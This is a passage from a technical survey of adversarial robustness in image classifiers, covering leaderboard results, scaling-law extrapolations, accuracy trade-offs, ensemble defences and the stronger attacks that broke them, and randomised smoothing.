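| RobustBench entry, 2019 | 89.69 | 59.53 | Unlabelled photographs |
| Wang et al., 2023 | 93.26 | 70.69 | Better generated images |
| Bartoldson et al., 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | More computation, better divided |
| Amini et al., 2024 | 93.63 | 75.28 | Flattening step after training |
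| Wu et al., 2025 | 95.76 | 74.97 | Large transformer, long training |

The last gain of 1.57 points is the least certain. The flattening step has a gradient of zero wherever it acts, so it masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They give two reasons to think the gain is real, both from tests on a small network. The step also helped against Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An adaptive attack that tried to avoid the flattened values lowered robust accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the 51.56% without the step. But they describe no such attack on the record network. A simple check would be to compute perturbations on that network without the step, where gradients are intact, and test them on the network with the step. Until someone tries such attacks, the 74.97% of Wu and colleagues may be the more dependable figure, because their transformer has no step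 that masks gradients.

Progress on the RobustBench leaderboard has since stalled. When *VanillaBench* surveyed it in July 2026, the newest entry dated from 2024 and the flattened network still ranked first.

On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is 4/255, a network from Mądry's laboratory has a robust accuracy of 32.2% on the 1,000 images that Scionis and colleagues used. The top network on RobustBench, a transformer with the same flattening step, has 62.12%, compared with 59.56% without the step. These figures are not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 figures because the perturbations are half as large and there are 1,000 classes instead of ten.

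### Robustness that does not carry over to new images

In standard training, networks can often fit their training images completely without losing accuracy on new ones. But in adversarial training, Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in 2020, robust accuracy on test images starts to fall after a certain point, even as it keeps rising on the training images. This is called robust overfitting.

The usual remedy is to stop training early. Wang and co-workers set aside 1,024 training images, attacked them after every pass through the data and kept the version of the network that did best. Wu and colleagues trained their transformer five times as long as their baseline and used the final version, and robust accuracy still improved. This suggests that a large supply of generated images prevents much of the overfitting, although Wu and colleagues did not test whether stopping early would have helped.

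A large gap remains even in the better networks. Amini and colleagues attacked Wang's network on training and test photographs with AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD.

| Photographs | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 99.37 | 94.69 |
| Test | 93.26 | 73.45 |

Under attack, the network misclassifies 26.6% of test photographs but only 5.3% of training photographs, a gap of 21 percentage points. Without an attack, the gap is 6 points. If the network classified new photographs as accurately as training photographs, about four fifths of its errors under attack would disappear.

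This supports the view that limited generalisation keeps networks vulnerable, at least after adversarial training. Schmidt and colleagues' network already had such a gap in 2018, and most progress since then has come from narrowing it, mainly by training on more images, as the sample-complexity argument predicts.

However, the 94.69% does not show what is achievable on new photographs, because the network saw each training photograph many times and may have memorised the answers. A network can reach high robust accuracy on its training photographs by memorising them, even if it cannot learn a robust rule for classifying new ones.

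### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to calculate how much adversarial training could improve with more data and larger networks. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. The networks saw nearly every image only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise.

The researchers also varied the quality of the images, which they measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a comparison of the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and 0 means the statistics match exactly. Their image sets ranged from 35.54, for a diffusion model that took only five steps per image, to 1.65, for the best generator.

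They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With their constants filled in, it is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89·(1 + F)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48·(1 + F)^0.16

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F the FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. The third depends only on image quality, so it sets a floor that larger networks and more images cannot lower. To turn loss into robust accuracy, they fitted a straight line:

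robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L

Their best network had N = 366 million and D = 500 million. If all its images matched the quality of the best generator's, F is 1.65 and the three terms are about 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. Their sum is 0.695, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of 73.7%. The measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The match is slightly closer than it should be, because the line predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

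Most of the loss in this example is the floor. With the same generator, even an infinitely large network trained on infinitely many images would reach only about 84%. With perfect images, F is 0 and the floor falls to 0.48, which corresponds to 89.8%, the predicted plateau near 90%.

Getting close to the plateau takes a lot of computation. An ordinary training step takes about as much as running the network forwards three times, once to get its answer and the equivalent of twice more to compute how to change the weights. In adversarial training, the ten PGD steps that attack each image take as much as about 20 forward runs, and the rest of the training step adds about seven. The total is 27, nine times as much as an ordinary step. Training takes about 7,822·N·D operations in all, or 1.4 × 10²¹ for the best network.

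The formula implies that each tenfold increase in computation, split optimally between network size and data, cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about a quarter. Halving that part takes about 370 times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, about 700 million times what their best network used. This would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

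### How far to trust the extrapolation

The formula predicts well near the data used to fit it. The largest training run in the fit took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and the formula still works for the best network, which took about six times as many. It also predicted the loss for two sets of generated images left out of the fit. But the estimate of 10³⁰ operations is more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run in the fit, and nobody has trained a network on generated images with an FID of 0.

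Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the law in three ways and considered the results similar. For 10²⁵ operations and images with an FID of 1.76, the three versions predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. On the straight line relating loss to robust accuracy, these correspond to 88%, 80% and 79%. The first version, the most optimistic, is a simple power law with no floor, so it cannot predict a plateau above zero loss. The plateau near 90% therefore depends partly on the choice of formula. At an FID of 0, the third version has a higher loss floor than the second, so its plateau is lower, at about 87%.

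Converting loss to accuracy adds another uncertainty. The straight line fits the observed networks closely, but it gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so the true relationship must curve somewhere. The plateau is at a loss of 0.48, well below the best network's loss of roughly 0.7. If the relationship curves between those two losses, the predicted accuracy at the plateau is wrong even if the loss formula is right.

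The agreement with human performance doesn't settle the matter either. The human estimate of 90.46% is rough, and with the published constants the formula levels off just below it, reaching 88.7% at 10³⁰ operations. A small change in that limit therefore determines whether networks match people with enormous amounts of compute or never do.

The law also describes only WideResNets trained in one particular way. Wu and colleagues reached higher robust accuracy with a transformer, and better training methods could change the constants or the exponents. Part of the floor may come from the attacks used in training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse that the training attack turned into something between a dog and a horse. They suggest removing such images from training because the original label is doubtful.

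The evidence for slow improvement is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a plateau. For WideResNets of this kind, a few more points of robust accuracy will take many times more computation. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is best read as a sign that scaling this method is impractical.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Amini and colleagues' small network by ten points. *VanillaBench* measures this loss for 186 robust models from RobustBench. It compares each one with the best standard model on the same dataset and, where possible, with a standard model of the same design. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The same-design column omits models that could be compared only with a related design.

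| Benchmark | Average gap to the best standard model | Average gap to the same design | Gap between the most robust and the best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.01 | 7.92 | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.71 | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.47 | 13.96 | 20.95 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 12.20 |

The comparison with the best standard model overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because some of those standard models were trained on far more data. The best one on ImageNet, CoCa (91.00%), was trained on huge collections of images and text. The comparison with the same design is fairer, but it covers only 10 models for CIFAR-100 and 9 for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 limit, and it uses published accuracies from different training procedures.

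Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, the most robust model correctly classifies only 75.13% of unaltered images and 44.78% of attacked ones. For most uses, an operator who expects few attacks would get fewer errors from a standard model.

The loss of clean accuracy in robust models has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of new robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 86.99% to 91.42% over the same period, with a peak of 93.16% in 2023. In the best case on two of the four benchmarks, the robust model's clean accuracy exceeds that of its matched standard model by about 0.4 points. Under the usual perturbation limit on CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS, a hybrid of a robust classifier and a standard one, comes closest to the best standard model, with a gap of 4.27 points.

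More data seems to explain much of this improvement. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy by 17 points. Their best transformer reaches 95.76% clean accuracy, only 3.74 points below the best standard model in VanillaBench, a smaller gap than the hybrid's.

Developers can also choose how much weight to give robustness. The networks of Wang, Bartoldson and Wu all use a loss called TRADES, which adds two parts:

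loss on the unaltered image + β · (how far an attack changes the network's output)

A larger β puts more weight on robustness, but when Wu and colleagues varied β from 2 to 6, robust accuracy stayed almost the same. It was 71.22% at β = 2, peaked at 71.31% at β = 3, and was 70.69% at β = 6. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% over the same range.

None of this refutes Tsipras and colleagues' argument that some tasks force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, however much data the network has. But on CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk as training data has grown, so a shortage of data must have caused part of it. It is unknown whether more data would eliminate the rest.

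### Attacks that the network did not train on

The accuracies on RobustBench are for one kind of perturbation at one size, and protection weakens quickly as the perturbation grows. The small network of Amini and colleagues, trained against attacks at 8/255, kept 49.12% accuracy at that limit but only 11.97% at 16/255.

Changing the kind of perturbation can do even more damage. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models under several limits, including the ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of the changes to all input values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, they set this limit to 12, so an attacker could change 12 of the 3,072 values from one extreme to the other. The usual ℓ∞ limit allows a total change of about 96, but only if the attacker spreads it evenly across all the values. A network can therefore learn to ignore faint changes everywhere and still fail when a few values change a lot.

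The table gives robust accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent, on 1,000 test images.

| Perturbations used in training | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, one of Wang's WideResNets | 67.8 | 71.1 | 11.3 |
| ℓ∞, a small ResNet-18 | 57.6 | 65.7 | 5.3 |
| ℓ2, a ResNet-18 | 44.1 | 77.1 | 43.1 |
| ℓ1 | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 together | 35.5 | 58.9 | 41.3 |
| ℓ0 (a limited number of pixels) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

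Wang's network loses more than 56 points of robust accuracy when the attacker switches from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 perturbations. It does well under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, but that limit is fairly weak. The two ResNet-18 networks allow the cleanest comparison, since they share a design and come from the same researchers. Compared with training on ℓ∞ perturbations, training on ℓ2 perturbations lowered robust accuracy by 13.5 points under the ℓ∞ limit but raised it by 37.8 points under the ℓ1 limit.

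Training on all three kinds of attack gave the fifth network some protection against each, but less than the best specialist had. The fifth network also differs from the others in ways besides its training attacks, so the comparison does not show how much protection a developer must give up to cover all three.

The results for ImageNet are similar but less uniform. One model trained on ℓ∞ perturbations kept 45.2% accuracy under the usual ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, but 6.5% at an ℓ2 limit of 3 and 8.6% at an ℓ1 limit of 40. Another model trained on ℓ∞ perturbations kept 51.3%, 34.3% and 40.9% under the same limits. Some designs or training procedures evidently protect against kinds of perturbation not used in training much better than others do.

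These failures are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial training teaches a network to recognise objects properly. A network that had learned what makes a cat a cat should recognise one whether an attacker spreads a small change over the whole image or concentrates it in a few places. Ilyas and colleagues' account explains the failures more easily, because it defines a robust feature relative to a particular set of permitted perturbations. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations discourages features that many faint changes can reverse, but a feature that depends strongly on a few pixels can survive it.

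### What each side can claim

Adversarially trained networks are much more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images, and generated data has narrowed this gap considerably. Clean and robust accuracy have also risen together. These findings partly support those who blame limited generalisation, because they are good evidence that a shortage of data limits adversarial training. But they do not support that group's original prediction about standard training. All the gains in the CIFAR-10 record came from networks trained on attacked images, and the standard network of Amini and colleagues failed almost completely at 3/255.

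Those who expect vulnerability to persist can point to slow improvement, the remaining loss of clean accuracy and weak protection against unfamiliar perturbations. This evidence favours the explanation based on what networks learn over the one based on geometry. Measurements of concentration on CIFAR-10 did not rule out robust accuracy above 93.7%, so networks at 75% are far below that limit. The predicted plateau near 90% does not prove there is a structural barrier either, because some attacked images no longer fit their label.

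## Ensembles of separate networks and the errors they share

An ensemble of separate networks usually averages their class probabilities or takes a majority vote. Developers have long used ensembles to raise ordinary accuracy, because networks that make different mistakes can outvote one another. The hope is that ensembles will also add robustness, because if different perturbations fool each network, a perturbation that fools one will leave the others right. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, draw the perturbations that fool each network as a circle. An attack on the ensemble has to lie where the circles overlap, so the defender should make the overlap small.

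In a discouraging early test in 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random starting weights and attacked them as one ensemble with ε = 0.25. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1%, and it was still 87.9% when they computed the perturbations against only one of the twelve networks.

### How often perturbations transfer, and why

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) measured transfer between large ImageNet networks, using one-step perturbations of up to 16/256. The table gives error rates as percentages.

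| Network under attack | No attack | Perturbation made against another network (Inception v4) | Perturbation made against the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0 | 43.8 | 69.6 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6 | 38.0 | 50.7 |

A perturbation made for another network caused about half as many extra errors as one made for the target network. Attacks with many steps more often fool the network they were designed against, but their perturbations transfer less reliably to other networks.

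An attacker can also use an ensemble. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that perturbations computed against five networks at once transferred better than those computed against one, and *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* attributes such gains to weaknesses the networks share. But Tramèr, Kurakin and their co-authors gained nothing by attacking three networks together.

Perturbations transfer partly because networks trained on similar photographs learn the same non-robust features. Networks trained on the same examples can also share flaws caused by too little training data, as in the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues.

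Networks also share errors for a geometric reason, since each can be fooled by perturbations in many different directions. Suppose that a network's loss rises linearly along its gradient, and that the shortest successful perturbation has length r. If the attacker can use perturbations of a greater length ε, about (ε/r)² mutually perpendicular ones succeed, or 49 when ε is seven times r. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues searched for such sets under a limit on the change to each pixel, and found more than 50 perpendicular perturbations for 30% of the images they tried on a standard Inception v3. The more of these perturbations a network has, the more likely it is to share some with another network.

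### What averaging can gain

A simplified calculation shows how much robustness an ensemble could gain from networks that fail under perturbations in different directions. It assumes that every network is linear near the image, although real networks are not.

Take M networks, and call the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one the margin. All the networks have the same margin m and gradients of the same length g, and every pair of gradients has the same cosine ρ. (A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.) An attacker needs a perturbation of length m/g to fool one network. Averaging the outputs leaves the margin at m, but the squared length of the averaged gradient is

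(1/M²) · (M·g² + M(M − 1)·ρg²) = g² · (1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M

The shortest perturbation that fools the ensemble is therefore longer by a factor of

√( M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ) )

| Networks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 1.41 |
| No limit | no limit | 10 | 3.2 | 1.41 |

If the gradients are correlated at all, the gain never exceeds 1/√ρ, however many networks the defender adds.

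The column for ρ = 0 shows a flaw in the original hope. Even when ten networks have perpendicular gradients, and so fail in completely different directions, one perturbation fools them all. The attacker adds up the ten separate perturbations, and because they are at right angles, the sum is only √10, or 3.2, times as long as each of them. A majority vote makes the attack easier still, because the attacker has to fool only six of the ten networks, which takes a perturbation √6, or 2.4, times as long as each separate one.

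Standard networks need a much larger gain. If a typical network fails at 0.5/255, reaching the usual limit of 8/255 requires a sixteenfold improvement. For an ensemble to achieve this, ρ must be below 1/256, or about 0.004, and even if ρ is zero, the ensemble needs 256 networks.

Gradients that point in opposing directions would shrink the average faster, because their ρ is negative. But the pairwise cosines of M gradients cannot all be below −1/(M − 1). If they all equal that bound, the averaged gradient is zero and the ensemble's output does not change near the image. The output must still change somewhere between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog for the ensemble to tell them apart.

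The calculation uses Euclidean length. Under a pixel-wise limit, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries replaces its length, and the factor stays roughly the same if those entries look like Gaussian noise. Curvature is the larger problem, because two gradients can be perpendicular at the image and line up a few steps away. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) still gives the broad prediction some support, reporting that ensembles with less aligned gradients were harder to fool.

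### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They studied three combinations and found that an attacker who knew the whole defence could find successful perturbations against each.

One ensemble for MNIST combined a generalist network that chose among all ten digits with 20 specialists that each chose among a subset, based on which digits attacks tend to confuse. Its designers expected that no attack could fool the generalist and every relevant specialist together, so disagreement would expose an attack. Any given digit is among the choices of 11 networks. He and colleagues minimised the sum of the losses of the 11 networks for a target digit and, for every image, found a perturbation that made all 11 choose that wrong digit. The perturbations had an average Euclidean length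 of 2.50, 81% more than for a single network. In the linear model, eleven perpendicular gradients would have raised the length by 232%. Part of the 81% may also reflect the random choice of targets. When the target happened to be a digit that attacks often produce from the original, the average length was 1.86.

Another combination used three detectors that different researchers had designed to flag attacked CIFAR-10 images, and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. The perturbation needed for a successful attack grew from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, still far below the usual limit of 0.5. He et al. suspected that perturbations made against one detector also fooled the others, so they attacked each detector separately and tried the resulting perturbations on the other two. The success rates ranged from 18% to 96%. Perturbations made against either of the two stronger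 detectors nearly always fooled the third, while those made against the third fooled the others only about a fifth of the time.

The remaining combination, feature squeezing, compares a network's answers on an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. On MNIST, the perturbations needed to fool the combination were 23% longer than those needed to fool colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 they were shorter, with an average length of 0.60 compared with 0.95 for colour reduction alone.

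These combinations had few parts. *ATHENA* (2020) argued that it is difficult to find two or three defences that work against every attack, but that many diverse defences could complement each other. It trains each of its networks on images altered in a particular way. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) then designed adaptive attacks against ensembles built from such transformations and concluded that these ensembles are less robust than expected.

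### Training one network on other networks' perturbations

Ensemble adversarial training uses several networks during training but produces only one. Tramèr, Kurakin and their co-authors devised it to fix a flaw in single-step adversarial training, which saves computation by perturbing each training image with one gradient step. That gradient comes from the network being trained, so training can lower the loss by making the gradient misleading instead of making the network robust. An Inception v3 network trained with the single-step method had an error rate of 26.6% under the one-step attack, but 64.8% when the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient.

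Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its perturbations from other networks that are already trained and fixed, so the new network cannot influence their gradients. It lowered the error rate of Inception ResNet v2 under the worst of 20 transferred attacks to 27.0%, compared with 34.5% for one-step adversarial training and 44.4% for standard training. Without an attack, the error rate was about 20% in each case.

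Diversity among the outside networks added little protection. For Inception v3, using three outside networks instead of two lowered the worst error rate only from 34.0% to 33.4%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained. The protection covered only transferred attacks. The networks were about as vulnerable as before to white-box attacks that took several steps or began with a random step.

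A 2017 competition showed how much such protection depends on the attacks people try. The Inception ResNet v2 network came first among 70 defences in the opening round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on an easy subset of ImageNet. Its developers then published it, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it. The final winner also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The best worst-case accuracy of any entry was 53.6%.

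### Training networks to fail differently

The networks in an ordinary ensemble differ because they start from different random weights. From 2019, several research groups tried to make them differ more by adding a term to the training loss.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted the networks to agree on the right answer and disagree about everything else. Their method, ADP, removes the right class from each network's list of probabilities, scales what remains to length 1 and rewards the squared volume that these lists span. For two networks this volume is 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their lists, so it reaches 1 when the networks spread their remaining doubt over entirely different classes. The reward is

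α · (entropy of the averaged prediction) + β · log(squared volume)

The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues prove that without it, the best solution is for every network to give the correct class a probability of 1, whatever the value of β. They expected perturbations to transfer less between networks that rank different classes second. They reported a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 48.4% when each pixel could change by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255. At a limit of 0.02 it was 30.4%, better than the 27.8% reported for an adversarially trained network.

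Kariyappa and Qureshi acted on the gradients directly. Their penalty, the gradient alignment loss or GAL, is

log of the sum, over all pairs of networks a and b, of exp(cosine between ∇ₓLₐ and ∇ₓL_b)

which is dominated by the most closely aligned pairs. They tested it only against transferred attacks. At a limit of 0.03, close to 8/255, an ordinary ensemble of five CIFAR-10 networks kept 8.6% accuracy under the worst of five attacks, and the diverse ensemble kept 50.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. At 0.09 the diverse ensemble kept only 11.7%. Ensemble adversarial training did better on its own at the smaller limit, with 65.9%, and the two methods together reached 71.3%.

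*DVERGE* (2020) starts from the non-robust features that networks share. According to *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021), each network trains on adversarial images generated from the other members. Each network thus learns to ignore patterns that fool the others. This resembles adversarial training, except that no network has to resist attacks on itself.

*TRS* (2021) adds a penalty for every pair of networks and addresses the curvature problem. As *LOTOS* (2024) summarises the argument, the networks' gradients must be misaligned at the image and must also change slowly as the image changes. If a gradient can rotate sharply within the range of perturbations allowed to the attacker, its direction at the original image does little to predict where the attack will end.

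### What stronger attacks left

ADP was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined in 2020. They suspected that the original attacks, with only ten small steps, had stopped too early. The table shows the results at the limit of 0.01 as they strengthened the attack.

| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
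| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, tried three times per image | 7 |
| Adding an attack that works inwards from misclassified images | 5 |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0 |

The ensemble made the attacker's search longer but did not remove the errors, probably because ADP rewards disagreement between the networks only on the training images. An attacker moves to nearby images, where nothing enforces that disagreement.

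The same study broke two other ensembles. One gave each class a binary codeword, such as 0110, and trained a separate network to predict each digit, so that a few wrong digits would not matter. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. A limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every photograph into the same grey square, so Tramèr and colleagues took the second figure as a sign of gradient masking. The cause was a chain of numerically unstable operations that merged the networks' outputs. When they removed these operations and used a better loss function, accuracy at 0.031 fell below 20%, and repeated attacks aimed at each wrong class brought it below 5%.

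The other ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks, two of which stored their numbers with very low precision. Its designers had measured 13.5% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three outputs and ran 100 steps of PGD, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at the smaller limit of 0.031. They had expected to need a loss function that accounted for the vote, but simple averaging was enough.

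*MORA* (2022) extended this testing to the later diversity methods. An ordinary attack on an ensemble adds up the members' gradients, which partly cancel when training has pushed them apart. MORA adjusts the weight of each member's gradient as the attack proceeds. It found that evaluations had overestimated the robustness of ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS to varying degrees, and it reduced most of the ensembles tested to nearly 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.02 (about 5/255, smaller than the usual 8/255). Combining DVERGE with adversarial training helped, but those ensembles became less robust as they gained members. Gradient masking also inflated the results of a later defence that combines the layers of a single network. That defence's robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024).

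Diversity may still help somewhat despite these results. In the linear calculation, ten networks with perpendicular gradients can withstand a perturbation about three times as large as one network can, and GAL's protection against transferred attacks may be real. But if a single network fails at 0.5/255, the ensemble would fail at about 1.6/255, so it would still score zero in any test at 8/255.

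### Ensembles of adversarially trained networks

The best evidence that an ensemble can add robustness comes from networks that are already somewhat robust. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) attacked the ensemble's averaged output at every training step and trained all the members to resist that attack. On CIFAR-10, they compared this with other ways of using the same resources. The robust accuracies below are for 500 steps of PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255.

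| Classifier | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One network, standard training | 4 |
| Two networks, standard training | 2 |
| One network, adversarial training | 44 |
| One network of about twice the size, adversarial training | 47 |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately and then averaged | 47 |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as one | 52 |

Averaging did not help the standard networks. Averaging two robust networks helped about as much as doubling the size of one (the two rows at 47%). Training the pair jointly added another five points with the same number of parameters. The jointly trained pair also had higher clean accuracy than the larger single network, at 87% against 85%.

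Joint training appears to work by dividing the task among the networks. In an ensemble of four networks trained jointly, the members had clean accuracies between 49.0% and 79.1% and robust accuracies between 23.7% and 43.9% when attacked individually. The ensemble reached 87.6% clean accuracy and 49.7% robust accuracy. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member is more confident on the images where it is robust, so it carries more weight in the average on those images, but they had not tested this.

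The five-point lead might shrink under stronger attacks. The four-network ensemble scored 52% under an ordinary 20-step attack, but 49.7% when the attacker treated the members as separate models and averaged their losses. A version that averaged raw scores instead of probabilities, which removes one possible source of gradient masking, scored 48.7%. Only the four-network ensemble was tested against these stronger attacks. If the two-network ensemble lost as much accuracy, its lead over a single network of equal size would fall to two or three points. The experiment also predates AutoAttack, and two ensemble sizes are too few to show whether the benefit keeps growing with more members.

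Even five points is modest beside the rise from 47% to 75% that data, computation and better designs have since brought to single networks.

Researchers have also applied adversarially trained ensembles to text. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines several detectors of hate speech, rumours and extremism. A language model first rewrites each post in several ways that keep its meaning. Every detector then scores every version, and another network weights the scores. Training alternates between the detectors and this weighting network, using separate data for each, so that the weights do not reflect answers the detectors have memorised. Chai and colleagues report better accuracy under both known and new attacks. Their argument for wide protection assumes that the detectors will classify the rewritten versions correctly, which is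 doubtful if an attacker can run the same language model and search for posts whose rewritten versions also escape detection.

### Mixing a robust network with a standard one

Some ensembles serve a different purpose, which is to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. MixedNUTS, the hybrid in VanillaBench's comparison, mixes the probabilities of a standard network and a robust one:

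(1 − α) · p_standard + α · p_robust

An attacker can make the standard network completely certain of a wrong class, which adds at most 1 − α to the mixture's probability for that class. The mixture still gives the right answer if the robust network's probability for the right class exceeds its probability for any other class by more than (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.7, the required lead is 0.43. With α = 0.5 it is 1, which no network can exceed, so the robust network needs more than half of the weight.

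On an unaltered image, the standard network's prediction prevails whenever the robust network has low confidence, so the scheme works best if the robust network's confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong, even under attack. At 65% confidence, which is typical of adversarially trained networks, its lead over the next class may be as small as 30 percentage points, and it would need 77% of the weight to guarantee that its prediction prevails. MixedNUTS therefore transforms the robust network's scores before mixing them, to widen the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

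All the guaranteed robustness of such a mixture comes from the robust member. The standard network improves accuracy on ordinary images and, when α is high enough, does little harm to accuracy under attack.

### Choosing a network at random

A defender can also pick one member at random for each image. The attacker may know all the members but must commit to a perturbation before the draw. Meunier and co-workers (2021) gave theoretical support for this kind of randomisation without assuming a particular attack strategy.

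For two networks chosen with equal probability, one can work out the benefit exactly. If some permitted perturbation fools both, the expected accuracy on that image is zero. If each network can be fooled but never by the same perturbation, the attacker must choose between them and the expected accuracy is one half. It is also one half if only one of them can be fooled. Averaged over all images,

robust accuracy = average of the two networks' robust accuracies + ½ · s

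where s is the share of images on which both networks can be fooled but only by different perturbations. The random choice beats the better network only if s is larger than the difference between their robust accuracies. Adding a much weaker network for the sake of variety is therefore likely to do harm.

For two standard networks with robust accuracies of zero, the formula gives at most 50%, and only if no perturbation fools both. The linear calculation suggests that this condition will almost never hold at the usual limit of 8/255. If each network fails at 1/255, a perturbation of 8/255 can fool up to 64 of them at once, even if all their gradients are perpendicular. Even if the ensemble does reach 50%, an attacker who can resubmit an image will probably succeed within a few tries.

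The robustness of random ensembles is also easy to overestimate. The usual attack follows the gradient averaged over the networks that might be drawn. If two networks have opposite gradients, the average is zero, so the attack stays at its starting point and finds no errors, even though attacking either network alone would succeed half the time. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) concludes that the reported gains "give a false sense of security" and proposes an attack better suited to such ensembles.

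### Robustness or a higher price for the attacker

An ensemble adds robustness if it reduces the number of images that have a successful perturbation within the limit. Joint adversarial training can do this because it penalises the perturbations that fool the members together. Averaging networks that are already robust also helps a little. Averaging standard networks can add too little robustness to matter at the usual limits, unless their gradients stay much closer to perpendicular throughout the attacker's range than anyone has shown to be possible.

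Ensembles increase the computation an attack needs. Computing a gradient through ten networks takes ten times as much computation as through one, but the defender also needs ten times as much to classify every image, attacked or not. Diversity training can make attacks need more computation without adding to what the defender needs to classify images. The ADP ensemble withstood a 10-step attack on nearly half of the images, and reducing that to 7% took 750 steps, or 75 times as much computation per image. For small image networks, this is still not much computation.

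Making attacks harder is more useful when the attacker cannot see the networks. GAL raised accuracy under transferred attacks from 8.6% to 50.0%, which could deter someone with a single chance and no feedback. But the attackers in that test used ordinary ensembles as their substitutes. An attacker who knows about the defence could train a diverse ensemble instead, and Kariyappa and Qureshi left open whether perturbations made against one would transfer better.

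## Ensembles over altered copies of one image

A defender can make an ensemble from a single network by running it on many altered copies of an image and combining the answers. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies, and a theorem gives a distance within which no perturbation can change the result. "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines copies at several resolutions with predictions from the network's intermediate layers. It has no such theorem, so the case for it depends on how it performs against the attacks people have tried.

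### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify an image x, the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs f on the result and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f chooses most often. Let pA be the probability that f gives this class for a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within a Euclidean distance of

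R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse Gaussian function from the calculation about errors in noise. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64.

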